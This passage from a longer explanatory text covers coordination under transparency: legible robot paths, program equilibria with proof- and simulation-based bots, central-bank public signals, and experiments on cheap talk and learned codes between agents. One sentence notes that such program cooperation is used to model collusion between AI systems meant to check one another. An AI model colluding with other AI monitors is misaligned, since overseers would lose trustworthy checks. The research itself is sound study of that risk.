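With weights that fall steadily from 5 after the first step to 0 after the last, the first route scores 0.53 for legibility and the second, in which the robot turns right at once, scores 0.95. Both routes take six steps, so they are equally predictable under this model. A partner who must be 75% sure of the goal before setting off can leave after one step on the second route, compared with five on the first.

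The 88% figure depends on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If each step counted half as much, the observer would be 73% sure after the first step right, and the same partner would have to wait for a second step.

When the robot can move in a straight line in any direction, making its path more legible also makes it longer. The shortest path to the right-hand goal is a diagonal 4.47 units long. After the robot has travelled one unit along it, the observer gives that goal a probability of 62%. If the robot instead moves one unit directly to the right and then turns towards the goal, the observer gives the goal a probability of 71% by the turn, but the whole path is 5.12 units long, about 15% longer. The more legible path is now less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. Whether the detour is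 worthwhile depends on what the partner gains by knowing the goal earlier.

Under this formula, the observer's confidence keeps rising as the robot exaggerates more. If the robot travels four units to the right before turning, that confidence reaches 94%, though the path is now almost twice as long as necessary. But this calculation compares only two goals. If the observer had initially given a third goal at (6, 0) a 5% chance and split the rest equally between the other two, they would think the third goal 84% likely by the time the robot turned. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore restrict their planner to a "trust region" of paths that are not too surprising. People in their studies became less confident about the robot's intent when its path went outside this region.

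### Programs that read each other

A moving robot reveals its policy gradually, while at the other extreme, each agent can read the other's whole policy before either acts. Game theorists model this by having players submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives both programs' source code, then cooperates or defects. A program that loops forever needs a default action, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests defection. In the payoffs used below, each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

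In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, each able to read the others, from which no player gains by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to a program that defects also changes the other program's action.

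The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

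### Cooperation by proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues designed programs that avoid this fragility in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The programs look for a mathematical proof about the other program's behaviour, so the wording of the code doesn't matter. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a version with a limited search, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof up to a fixed length and cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

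Against a program that always defects, DupocBot finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, because a sound proof system proves only true claims. Against one that always cooperates, it finds a short proof and cooperates. The outcome is harder to see when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, so one might expect both searches to fail.

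Both copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the claim that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. From the program's code, the proof system can prove that if P has a proof, P is true, since each copy would find the proof and cooperate. Löb showed that a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim. Ignoring the length limit, the argument runs as follows.

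1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Arithmetic allows this kind of self-reference, because numbers can serve as codes for sentences and proofs.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining this with L it can prove P.
3. If P is provable, both copies find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if L is provable, then P is true. This is what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
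5. L is therefore provable, and so, by step 2, is P.

The search succeeds because it never has to follow the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Two copies of DupocBot also form a program equilibrium. DupocBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate too, so no program can get a payoff of 3 by exploiting it.

The same logic can produce mutual defection. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect also defects against its own copy. If there were a proof that the program defects against its copy, each copy would find it and defect. The claim would again be true if provable, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets DupocBot.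 Each program's rule is the other's with cooperation and defection swapped, so they must take opposite actions. No program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, so DupocBot defects and the other program cooperates.

An agent that can read a policy may still be unable to work out what the policy implies. DBot, a program in the paper by Duclaux and colleagues, simulates its opponent against an unconditional defector and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against the unconditional defector, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search in the simulated match fails. Whether that proof is short enough for DupocBot's search to find is an unsolved question in mathematical logic. If it is too long, DupocBot defects even though DBot cooperates and DupocBot has read all of DBot's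 code.

An exhaustive search through long proofs would take far too much computing time, so Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about how their programs behave instead of running the searches.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also simulate the other program and copy its action. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. To avoid this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and takes the same action.

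When two copies of the program meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average, including the first. The last run cooperates, the run above it copies that action, and so on back to the first run, so the two programs always cooperate.

A small risk of exploitation remains. An unconditional defector gets 3 whenever Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 0 the rest of the time, for an average of 3ε, or 0.15 if ε is 5%. More generally, suppose the other program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the other player's expected payoff works out as

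3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below two-thirds, and reaches 2 when p is 1. The best response is therefore to cooperate every time, and two copies of the program form an equilibrium. Unlike DupocBot, this program can be run as written, but it must be able to execute the other agent's policy repeatedly.

### How reading policies creates a coordination game

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when players can submit these programs. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can get no more than 0, and might as well submit the same program. Transparency doesn't change this, because a program that ignores what it reads gives the other player no reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, but readable programs add others, so the players need to coordinate on the same one.

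Suppose the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself has two versions, A and B, which differ by one comment. The table shows the payoffs when each player chooses A, B or a program that always defects.

| | Version A | Version B | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Version B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Always defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria: both players choose version A, both choose version B, or both always defect. Choosing between A and B is a matching game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Two players who both want to cooperate can end up with nothing because they chose different versions. Either version would also end in mutual defection with DupocBot. Programs that look for proofs or run simulations reduce this problem because they can cooperate with many other programs, not only their own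 copies.

Readable programs can also create disagreements over how to share the gains. Suppose Pat's program cooperates half the time if Chris submits one particular program, and always defects otherwise. That program always cooperates with Pat's and defects against anything else. Pat gets 2.5 on average and Chris gets 0.5. Chris would rather have an equal deal, but would get at most 0 by submitting any other program, so this pair is an equilibrium too. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium, which favours Chris just as strongly. The players again face a game like the battle of the sexes, and must settle which programs to submit by talking, convention or some other means.

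### When agents see only part of each other's policies

Agents can rarely see all of one another's code. They may know only which company made the other agent, or how it behaved in a few tests. Such information is useless if an agent can change its behaviour without changing what others see. If Pat can replace a cooperative program with an identical-looking one that defects, Chris can't make cooperation depend on which program Pat chose. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can always make such undetectable changes, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises between programs are exactly those of the original game. In their example, an agent is known only through tests, which deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real situation.

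To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues give each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. A second setting, which they call caution, is how certain a program must be before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates if it is at least 80% likely to be facing one of the programs it would cooperate with.

They measure transparency by the share of uncertainty that the available information removes on average:

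t = 1 − (uncertainty that remains) / (uncertainty at the start).

The main library contains eight programs, including DupocBot, its mirror image, DBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. If all eight are equally likely, a program starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about its opponent, since three yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the opponent. At t = 0 the programs learn nothing, and at t = 1 they know exactly which program they face. At t = 0.5, an average of 1.5 bits remains, about as much as in a choice among three equally likely programs.

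The researchers varied the transparency t in steps of 0.01 and computed the equilibria at each level. They did this for two kinds of partial information. In the first, programs were easy to confuse if they behaved similarly towards the rest of the library. In the second, they were easy to confuse if their code was similar. For each level of caution, the table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared.

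| Caution | Programs confused by behaviour | Programs confused by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and those that require certainty need full transparency. Cooperation becomes possible abruptly at each threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and programs that are confused by behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 there is also an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, including full transparency.

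Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution to see which equilibrium a population might reach. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew when its payoff was above average. At full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, usually alongside the program that always cooperates and one that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. With partial transparency, populations at or above the threshold also reached full cooperation. Below it they reached mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

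These simulations support the idea that transparency can help select a good equilibrium as well as create one. But the exact thresholds are weak evidence about agents outside the model, because the library is small, the starting populations were drawn evenly from all possible mixtures, and a program choosing among eight known candidates has a much easier task than an agent facing an unfamiliar one.

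The main results also assume that DupocBot fails to prove that programs such as DBot will cooperate. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation at full transparency, but partial transparency no longer produced a single threshold for each level of caution. Adding two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or its mirror image reduced the share of cooperative outcomes from 100% to 97.5%.

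Cooperation between the programs isn't necessarily good for anyone else. Duclaux and colleagues use it to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

### When a public signal gets too much weight

In the cases so far, more accurate information has made it easier for agents to reach a good outcome, but *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes a case in which it can leave them worse off. In its model, many agents, such as firms setting prices, each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close to the true state of the economy, θ, and to the numbers the others choose, with weight 1 − r on matching θ and r on matching the others.

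The agents can't observe θ directly. They all see the same public signal, such as a central bank's forecast, and each also sees a private signal. Each signal equals θ plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private signal.

An agent who cared only about θ would weight the signals by their precision, giving the public one α/(α + β). But the public signal also helps predict what others will do, because they have all seen it. Suppose the two kinds of signal are equally precise, and an agent sees a public signal of 4 and a private signal of 10. Her best estimate of θ is 7. She expects the others' private signals to average 7 as well, so she expects their estimates to average 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7. By the same reasoning, what she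 expects them to expect of one another is lower still, and each further step is closer to 4. In equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is

α / (α + (1 − r)β),

which is more than its precision justifies whenever r is above zero. With r = 0.75, the agent in the example chooses 5.2. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same heightened sensitivity to public information in a broader class of economies where agents benefit from acting alike.

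Errors in private signals largely cancel out across the population, but an error in the public signal pulls everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin measure the harm by the average squared distance between the agents' choices and θ, which is

(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)².

A small increase in the precision of the public signal raises this loss if and only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is positive only when r is above one half, that is, when the agents care more about matching one another than about matching θ. The table shows the results for r = 0.75 and β = 1.

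| Precision of public signal, α | Weight agents give it | Weight its precision justifies | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 89% | 67% | 0.41 |

A vague public signal is worse than none until its precision reaches half that of a private one. Morris and Shin argue that public bodies should consider this when deciding whether to release preliminary figures. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly publication of its trade balance because noise in the monthly figures seemed to be making financial markets too volatile.

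Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, shows that the model mostly supports transparency, although many readers took the original paper as an argument against it. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as a single agent's private signal. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does, and he cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. If the two signals are equally precise, agents are always better off with the public signal than without it.

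In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions about the original model. They pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be almost as precise as a private one to be better than none. They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share an error, as they might if everyone had absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. A central bank can then do better by leaving out some of its information, even though this makes its published estimate less precise. James and Lawler (2007) let the central bank influence the economy through its own policy as well as its announcements, and found that disclosing its information is then always undesirable. Svensson's reply therefore settles what realistic precision levels imply in the original model, but the case for disclosure still depends on what else the central bank can do.

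The effect of a public signal also depends on whether matching is valuable in itself. In Morris and Shin's model, matching has no value to the group, because any agent who gains by being closer to the others does so at someone else's expense. For drivers and stag hunters, by contrast, a mismatch hurts them without benefiting anyone. Suppose the group's loss gives weight r to the average squared distance between agents' choices and weight 1 − r to the distance from θ. With the numbers used in the table, the total loss is 1.75 without a public signal and 1 when α is 1/8, and it keeps falling as the signal becomes more precise. The agents rely on the public signal exactly as much as before, but the harm from its errors is now smaller than the benefit of acting alike.

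## Laboratory experiments with people

Whether a stag hunter will trust a companion, with or without a promise, depends on what people expect of one another. The paid volunteers in the experiments below usually know the payoffs and sit at separate desks. In the two-player games, they also change partners after every round and don't learn who their partners are, so nobody can build a reputation.

### Groups that cannot talk

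Coordinating without messages is especially hard in the *minimum-effort game*, a stag hunt for groups. It resembles a production line that can move only as fast as its slowest worker. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play it for eight rounds. In each round, every player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

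If all nine players choose 7, each earns $1.30. If all choose 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium when everyone chooses it, because a player who then raises their effort by one unit loses 10 cents, while a player who lowers it by one unit saves 10 cents but loses 20 cents because the group's minimum falls.

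Suppose a player expects each of the other eight to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all eight choose 7 is above one half. If they decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to choose 7.

Much of the research on this game builds on *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Charness (1998) reports in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, an earlier version of *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, that in that 1990 study small groups with fixed members converged on the best outcome and large groups did not.

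Blume and Ortmann's four silent groups show how this failure happens. In the first round, about 80% of players chose 7, so most started out optimistic. But if each player has an 80% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all eight of a player's companions do so is only 17%. In three of the four groups, one player chose 1 in the first round, and the others quickly lowered their effort. By the end, no group had a majority choosing 7. Average earnings over the eight rounds ranged from $4.23 to $4.90, although any player could have guaranteed $5.60 by choosing 1 every time.

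Blume and Ortmann cite experiments in which more rounds of play, or smaller steps between the available choices, helped some groups that couldn't communicate move towards the best outcome. In another experiment, players bid for the right to take part and then coordinated on the best outcome. A high bid makes sense only for someone who expects the game to go well, so players could infer one another's expectations from the price.

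### One speaker or two

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues compared letting one player send a message with letting both send messages at the same time. One of their games was a stag hunt in which each player earned 1,000 points if both hunted stag, 800 for hunting hare whatever the other player did, and nothing for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average only if the other player is more than 80% likely to hunt stag too. The table gives the results that Charness reports for the last 11 of the 22 rounds.

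| Messages | Pairs in which both hunted stag |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From one player | 53% |
| From both players | 90% |

When only one player sends a message, the listener learns something about the speaker's plans, but the speaker must guess whether the listener believed the message. In the first 11 rounds, listeners who received a "stag" message hunted stag 82% of the time, barely above the 80% needed to make stag the better choice for the speaker. Both players hunted stag in 65% of pairs during those rounds, compared with 53% later. When both players announce stag, each has some evidence about the other's plans.

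Cooper and colleagues also tested games with a cooperative strategy, which pays both players well if both choose it, although each could gain by abandoning it. In these games, a message from one player made the best equilibrium more common, while messages from both didn't always reduce coordination failures. This is probably because two players who speak at once can contradict each other, and the cooperative strategy gives them another option to name. A second speaker is therefore more likely to help when the main obstacle is doubt about a plan that both players already favour than when it is disagreement about which plan to follow.

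### Tests of Aumann's objection

Aumann's objection doesn't apply to that stag hunt, because a hare hunter gains nothing from the other player's trust. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested the objection in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Half played the same stag hunt. The rest played a version in which a hare is worth 900 if the other player hunts stag and 700 if the other player also hunts hare. Each person played ten rounds, always against a different opponent. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer. The last column of the table follows from the outcomes and payoffs.

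| Hare is worth | Messages | Both hunted stag | Players mismatched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in any case | No | 2% | 30% | 684 |
| 800 in any case | Yes | 70% | 13.5% | 886 |
| 900 or 700 | No | 5.5% | 27% | 649 |
| 900 or 700 | Yes | 18.5% | 47% | 638 |

The change in payoffs made little difference to silent players, but it greatly reduced the benefit of talking. With the second set of payoffs, messages left players slightly worse off on average. Messages led more people to risk hunting stag, but too few of their partners did the same, so nearly half of all pairs mismatched.

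People announced stag about equally often in both games but followed through less often in the second. After both players had announced stag, more than 96% of choices in the first game were stag, compared with fewer than half in the second. Overall, those who announced stag chose it 87% of the time in the first game and 45% in the second. Choosing stag in the second game requires 87.5% confidence that the other player will too, so players were right to doubt the announcements. Messages still raised the share of stag choices in that game by a statistically significant amount, so they must have conveyed some information.

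Charness's results look very different. He gave students in Barcelona three versions of Aumann's game, in which a player should hunt stag only if about 67%, 86% or 87.5% sure that the other player will too. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by ticking a box on a slip of paper. With messages, both players hunted stag in 86% of pairs, with little difference between the three versions. Without messages, the rate was 16% according to the paper's tables and 19% according to its text.

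Charness also tested Farrell's reply to Aumann that an announcement is more credible if the speaker has not yet decided what to do. In some sessions, with the same payoffs as before, speakers had to record their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this. In other sessions, players faced a prisoner's dilemma, and speakers sent the message before choosing their action.

| Game and order | Speakers who announced stag or cooperation | Of these, speakers who acted accordingly | Pairs in which both did so |
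|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, 94% of speakers who announced stag hunted it, more than enough to justify believing them in all three versions. When the action came first, the figure was 57%, too low to justify believing them in any version. This supports Farrell's view that timing matters. But the action-first sessions included only six groups of six players, and the groups varied widely. Two hunted stag almost every time, two soon hunted almost nothing but hare, and two were still mixed at the end. Charness found no statistically significant difference between the results of the action-first sessions and those of players who had no messages.

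It isn't clear why messages worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. One difference is that both players sent messages in Manchester and only one did in Barcelona. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret when each sender has a reason to mislead. But having two senders helped in the stag hunt that Cooper and colleagues tested, so it isn't always a handicap. Another possible reason is that handwritten ticks seem more binding than words on a screen. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions, a written message alone didn't make people keep their word, but writing could still add to their reluctance to lie.

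The two groups of students may have had different expectations. In the Barcelona version that required 87.5% confidence, players chose stag 29% of the time without messages, compared with 19% in Manchester. People who already lean towards stag need less reassurance. Charness proposed repeating the experiment with different groups of students and identical messages, which would distinguish between these explanations.

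Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between the studies. In Manchester, giving speakers a reason to mislead made their announcements much less effective. In Barcelona, announcements were very effective even though speakers had such a reason, as long as they spoke before choosing their actions. Aumann identified a real weakness in these announcements, but whether it stops people from coordinating also depends on who is playing and when they speak.

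### Messages in groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann let eight other groups send messages in the minimum-effort game. Before each round, every player sent a number from 1 to 7, and everyone then saw how many players had sent each number. Six of these groups finished with a majority choosing 7, compared with none of the four silent groups. Average earnings over the eight rounds were $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without.

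Messages made almost no difference in the first round, when about 80% of players chose 7 with or without them. They helped in later rounds, probably by letting groups recover from a bad start. Players in a silent group saw only the lowest effort anyone had chosen, so they couldn't tell whether one person had chosen a low effort or eight had. Players who could send messages saw before the next round how many of the others still said they would choose 7.

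Aumann's objection applies to this game too, since each player wants the others to work hard, whatever that player plans to do. Most players told the truth anyway, and 86% of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. But in the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and then chose something lower. One of these groups ended at the lowest effort and the other settled at around 4 or 5. Players in one talking group earned an average of $3.90, less than in any silent group. Messages can therefore hurt a group if some members keep trusting announcements that others don't honour.

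The researchers also tested a median game, in which payoffs depend on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest, so one pessimist can't lower everyone's payoffs. A player who plans to choose 4 also has no reason to announce 7, because a median far above 4 would reduce that player's earnings. Messages increased the share of players choosing 7 in the first round from 29% to 54%. By the end, a majority was choosing 7 in seven of the eight groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without.

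Both results come from few groups. The difference in final outcomes is statistically significant at the 5% level for the median game but only at the 10% level for the minimum-effort game. The two games were also played at different universities, so comparing talking and silent groups within each game is safer than comparing the two games.

### Seeing what a partner did last time

People can also predict a partner's behaviour from the partner's past actions. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared this kind of information with messages in three games. In some sessions, one player in each pair told the other what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what their new partner had done in the previous round against somebody else. In a third set of sessions, players received neither kind of information.

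The games were a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In chicken, each player can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 70. If only one yields, that player gets 50 and the other gets 80. If neither yields, each gets 40. The table shows how much of the available payoff players obtained, where 0% is the lowest possible total for a pair and 100% is the highest.

| Game | No information | Message | Partner's last action |
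|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 45% | 80% | 64% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11% | 26% | 27% |
| Chicken | 70% | 74% | 78% |

This pattern broadly follows the theory of when talk is credible. In this stag hunt, a hare is worth 55 whatever the partner does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Messages in that game matched the sender's next action 89% of the time, compared with 80% for past actions. In the other two games, players could gain by misleading their partners, and past actions matched the next action more often than messages did, by 72% to 63% in the prisoner's dilemma and 67% to 54% in chicken.

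The payoff differences between messages and past actions are less certain, because none is statistically significant at the 5% level. There were only three stag hunt sessions of each kind, and each session counts as one independent observation in such a test. In the stag hunt, messages produced significantly higher payoffs than no information, but past actions did not.

Seeing past actions helped less in the stag hunt partly because players didn't make full use of what they saw. A player needed to be more than 75% sure that their partner would hunt stag before doing the same. Yet 56% of players who learned that their partner had hunted hare in the previous round hunted stag anyway. Only 41% of these partners then hunted stag, so hunting stag earned 35 on average, compared with 55 for hunting hare. After receiving a message that said "hare", 13% of players hunted stag. Perhaps players discounted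 the past action because their partner might have been responding to a different opponent. A message is about the next round, whereas a player who sees a past action has to guess whether the partner will repeat it.

In the game of chicken, information about past actions raised payoffs without improving coordination. Players reached one of the two stable outcomes, in which one yields and the other stands firm, 44% of the time, compared with 48% when they had no information. They earned more because they yielded more often, and two players who both yield get 140 between them, 10 more than in either stable outcome. The success of a signal can therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures stability or total payoff.

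The prisoner's dilemma results also differ from Charness's. Duffy and Feltovich found that 40% of choices were cooperative when players could send messages, up from 22% without them, while Charness found only 10% with messages. The payoffs may explain the difference. In Charness's experiment, a player gained more by defecting against a cooperative partner (30, compared with 10 in Duffy and Feltovich's), and the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection was smaller (20, compared with 30).

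Seeing a long record of someone's past actions may not help much more than seeing a single action, even though one action is a small sample of their policy. *Coordination with communication under oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which some players saw every decision their partner had made with previous partners. This worked about as well as a message from the partner, which didn't make outcomes efficient enough to solve the coordination problem.

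Being able to both talk and see each other's past choices doesn't necessarily make people cooperate more. Duffy and Feltovich cite a 1997 experiment by Wilson and Sell in which players repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a common fund. Players contributed less when they could only talk, or only see past contributions, than when they could do neither. When they could do both, they contributed about as much as when they could do neither.

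### When sending a message costs something

Outside the laboratory, even a short message takes time. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016), Blume, Kriss and Weber let both players decide before each round whether to send a message, and charged them if they did. They used the same stag hunt as Cooper and colleagues, with 1,000 points for a shared stag and 800 for a hare. Players changed partners at random over 40 rounds.

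| Cost of a message | Players who announced stag | Players who hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a cost of 10 points deterred most people from sending messages, but they still hunted stag almost as often as when messages were free. When messages cost 300 points, people also sent few of them, but mostly hunted hare.

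*Forward induction*, which means interpreting a player's earlier choices on the assumption that they were rational, can explain the difference. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect to hunt hare, and a message costs 100. If Ann pays to announce stag, Bob can infer that she isn't planning to hunt hare, because that would leave her with 700 when she could have had 800 by staying silent. She must be hoping for a shared stag, which would leave her with 900, so Bob should join her. Either player could get them out of the bad equilibrium this way. If neither does, each can infer that the other already expects to hunt stag. But when a message costs 300, even a shared stag would leave the sender with only 700, so nobody has a reason to send one, and players can't infer anything from silence.

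Players may not have reasoned through all these steps, but the pattern didn't depend on long experience. About 80% hunted stag in the first round when a message cost 10 or 100. The comparison with silent play is weaker, because only three sessions had no messages and players in one of them converged on stag anyway.

Other experiments cited by Blume and colleagues suggest that having to pay for communication can be a serious obstacle to coordination. In one, by Dietmar Fehr, two groups of three could vote to pay for communication before merging. They rarely did, and the merged groups failed to coordinate. In a market-entry experiment, messages helped, but players held back from sending them, hoping others would pay instead. Pairs who agreed on the best outcome were able to coordinate when they had the option to talk, even without using it, but that result may not extend to larger groups or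 to people with conflicting interests.

### Students, small stakes and short menus

Most of these players were university students, and some had studied game theory. Of the first 120 people in the experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues, 102 were students, and 58 of those were taking subjects that probably included some of it. Such players may be quicker than most people to spot the best outcome, or more alert to reasons for distrust.

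The stakes were low, though not trivial for students. People in Manchester earned an average of £8.20 in less than an hour, about twice the hourly wage for local bar work at the time. But in the experiment with costly messages, a shared stag was worth only 8 cents more per round than a pair of hares. Nobody had to risk savings, a career or their safety on another person's word. Higher stakes could make people more careful about trusting others, but could also give them a stronger reason to keep promises. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

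The messages were also much simpler than ordinary conversation. Players usually picked an action from a short list. They couldn't ask a question, give a reason, or say "I'll hunt stag if you will". They didn't need to work out a shared code because the messages used the same labels as the actions. The experiments therefore tested whether people believe a clear message, not whether strangers can agree on what an unfamiliar signal means, which was the problem with the light in the guessing game. Charness suggests that more personal contact, such as speaking face to face, may make people more reluctant to break their word.

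Jacquemet and colleagues tried to strengthen messages without changing the payoffs. In their game, the receiver can take a safe 9.75 euros or trust the sender. A receiver who trusts gets 10 euros if the sender helps and 3 otherwise, so trusting is worthwhile only if the sender is more than 96% likely to help. The sender gets 5 euros for helping a trusting receiver, 4.75 for not helping, and 3 if the receiver takes the safe amount. Before some sessions, the researchers invited each participant to sign an oath to tell the truth, and 90% did.

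| Condition | Receiver trusted and sender helped |
|---|---|
| No messages, no oath | 41.3% |
| No messages, oath | 35.7% |
| Messages, no oath | 52.7% |
| Messages, oath | 75.0% |

Without the oath, receivers who trusted the sender got the helpful choice 89% of the time and earned an average of 9.22 euros, less than the safe amount. With the oath, they got it 97% of the time and averaged 9.79 euros, just above the safe amount. Jacquemet and colleagues also tried wording the messages as promises, without an oath, and found no effect.

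The oath made no significant difference when players couldn't talk, so it seems to have worked by making messages more truthful and more widely believed rather than by making people more cooperative in general. Receivers under oath behaved much like people who had played the same game with automated partners whose choices were certain. Some people played safe even with the automated partners, so better communication might not have changed their minds.

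## Simulations with trained agents

Unlike the students in Manchester and Barcelona, who shared a language before the experiments began, agents trained by *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and error which actions earn a reward) start with none. Researchers can watch two such agents develop a code, then pair each with a new partner to see whether the code still works.

### How two agents learn a code

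The guessing game with the light, which Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, comes from this research. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which Alice gives up 3 points to let Bob see the animal, and either player can quit for 1 point. A guess still wins or loses 10 points. (A Dec-POMDP is a game whose players share a reward but see different things.)

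An accident early in training can connect "on" with cats, even though nothing in the rules does. Say Bob happens to guess "cat" 55% of the time when the light is on and 45% of the time when it is off, and otherwise guesses "dog". When Alice sees a cat, "on" then earns 1 point on average and "off" loses 1, so she learns to use "on" for cats a little more often. That makes "cat" a better guess when the light is on, so Bob guesses it more often too. These changes reinforce each other until the pair earns 10 points every time. If Bob had happened to guess "cat" more often when the light was off, the same process would have produced the opposite code.

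Separately trained pairs of agents that settle on a light code choose each of the two possible codes about half the time. If two such pairs swap partners, the new pairs score 0 on average, less than they would get by quitting.

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) credits Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2016) with the first study of agents that learn to communicate in this way. Foerster and colleagues tried two methods. In one, an agent treats sending a message as another action and learns from the reward that follows. In the other, training also shows the sender how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's results, which is much more informative than a single score. Under both methods, agents learn what a message means only by training together, so a newcomer has no way to look it up.

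### Testing whether messages matter

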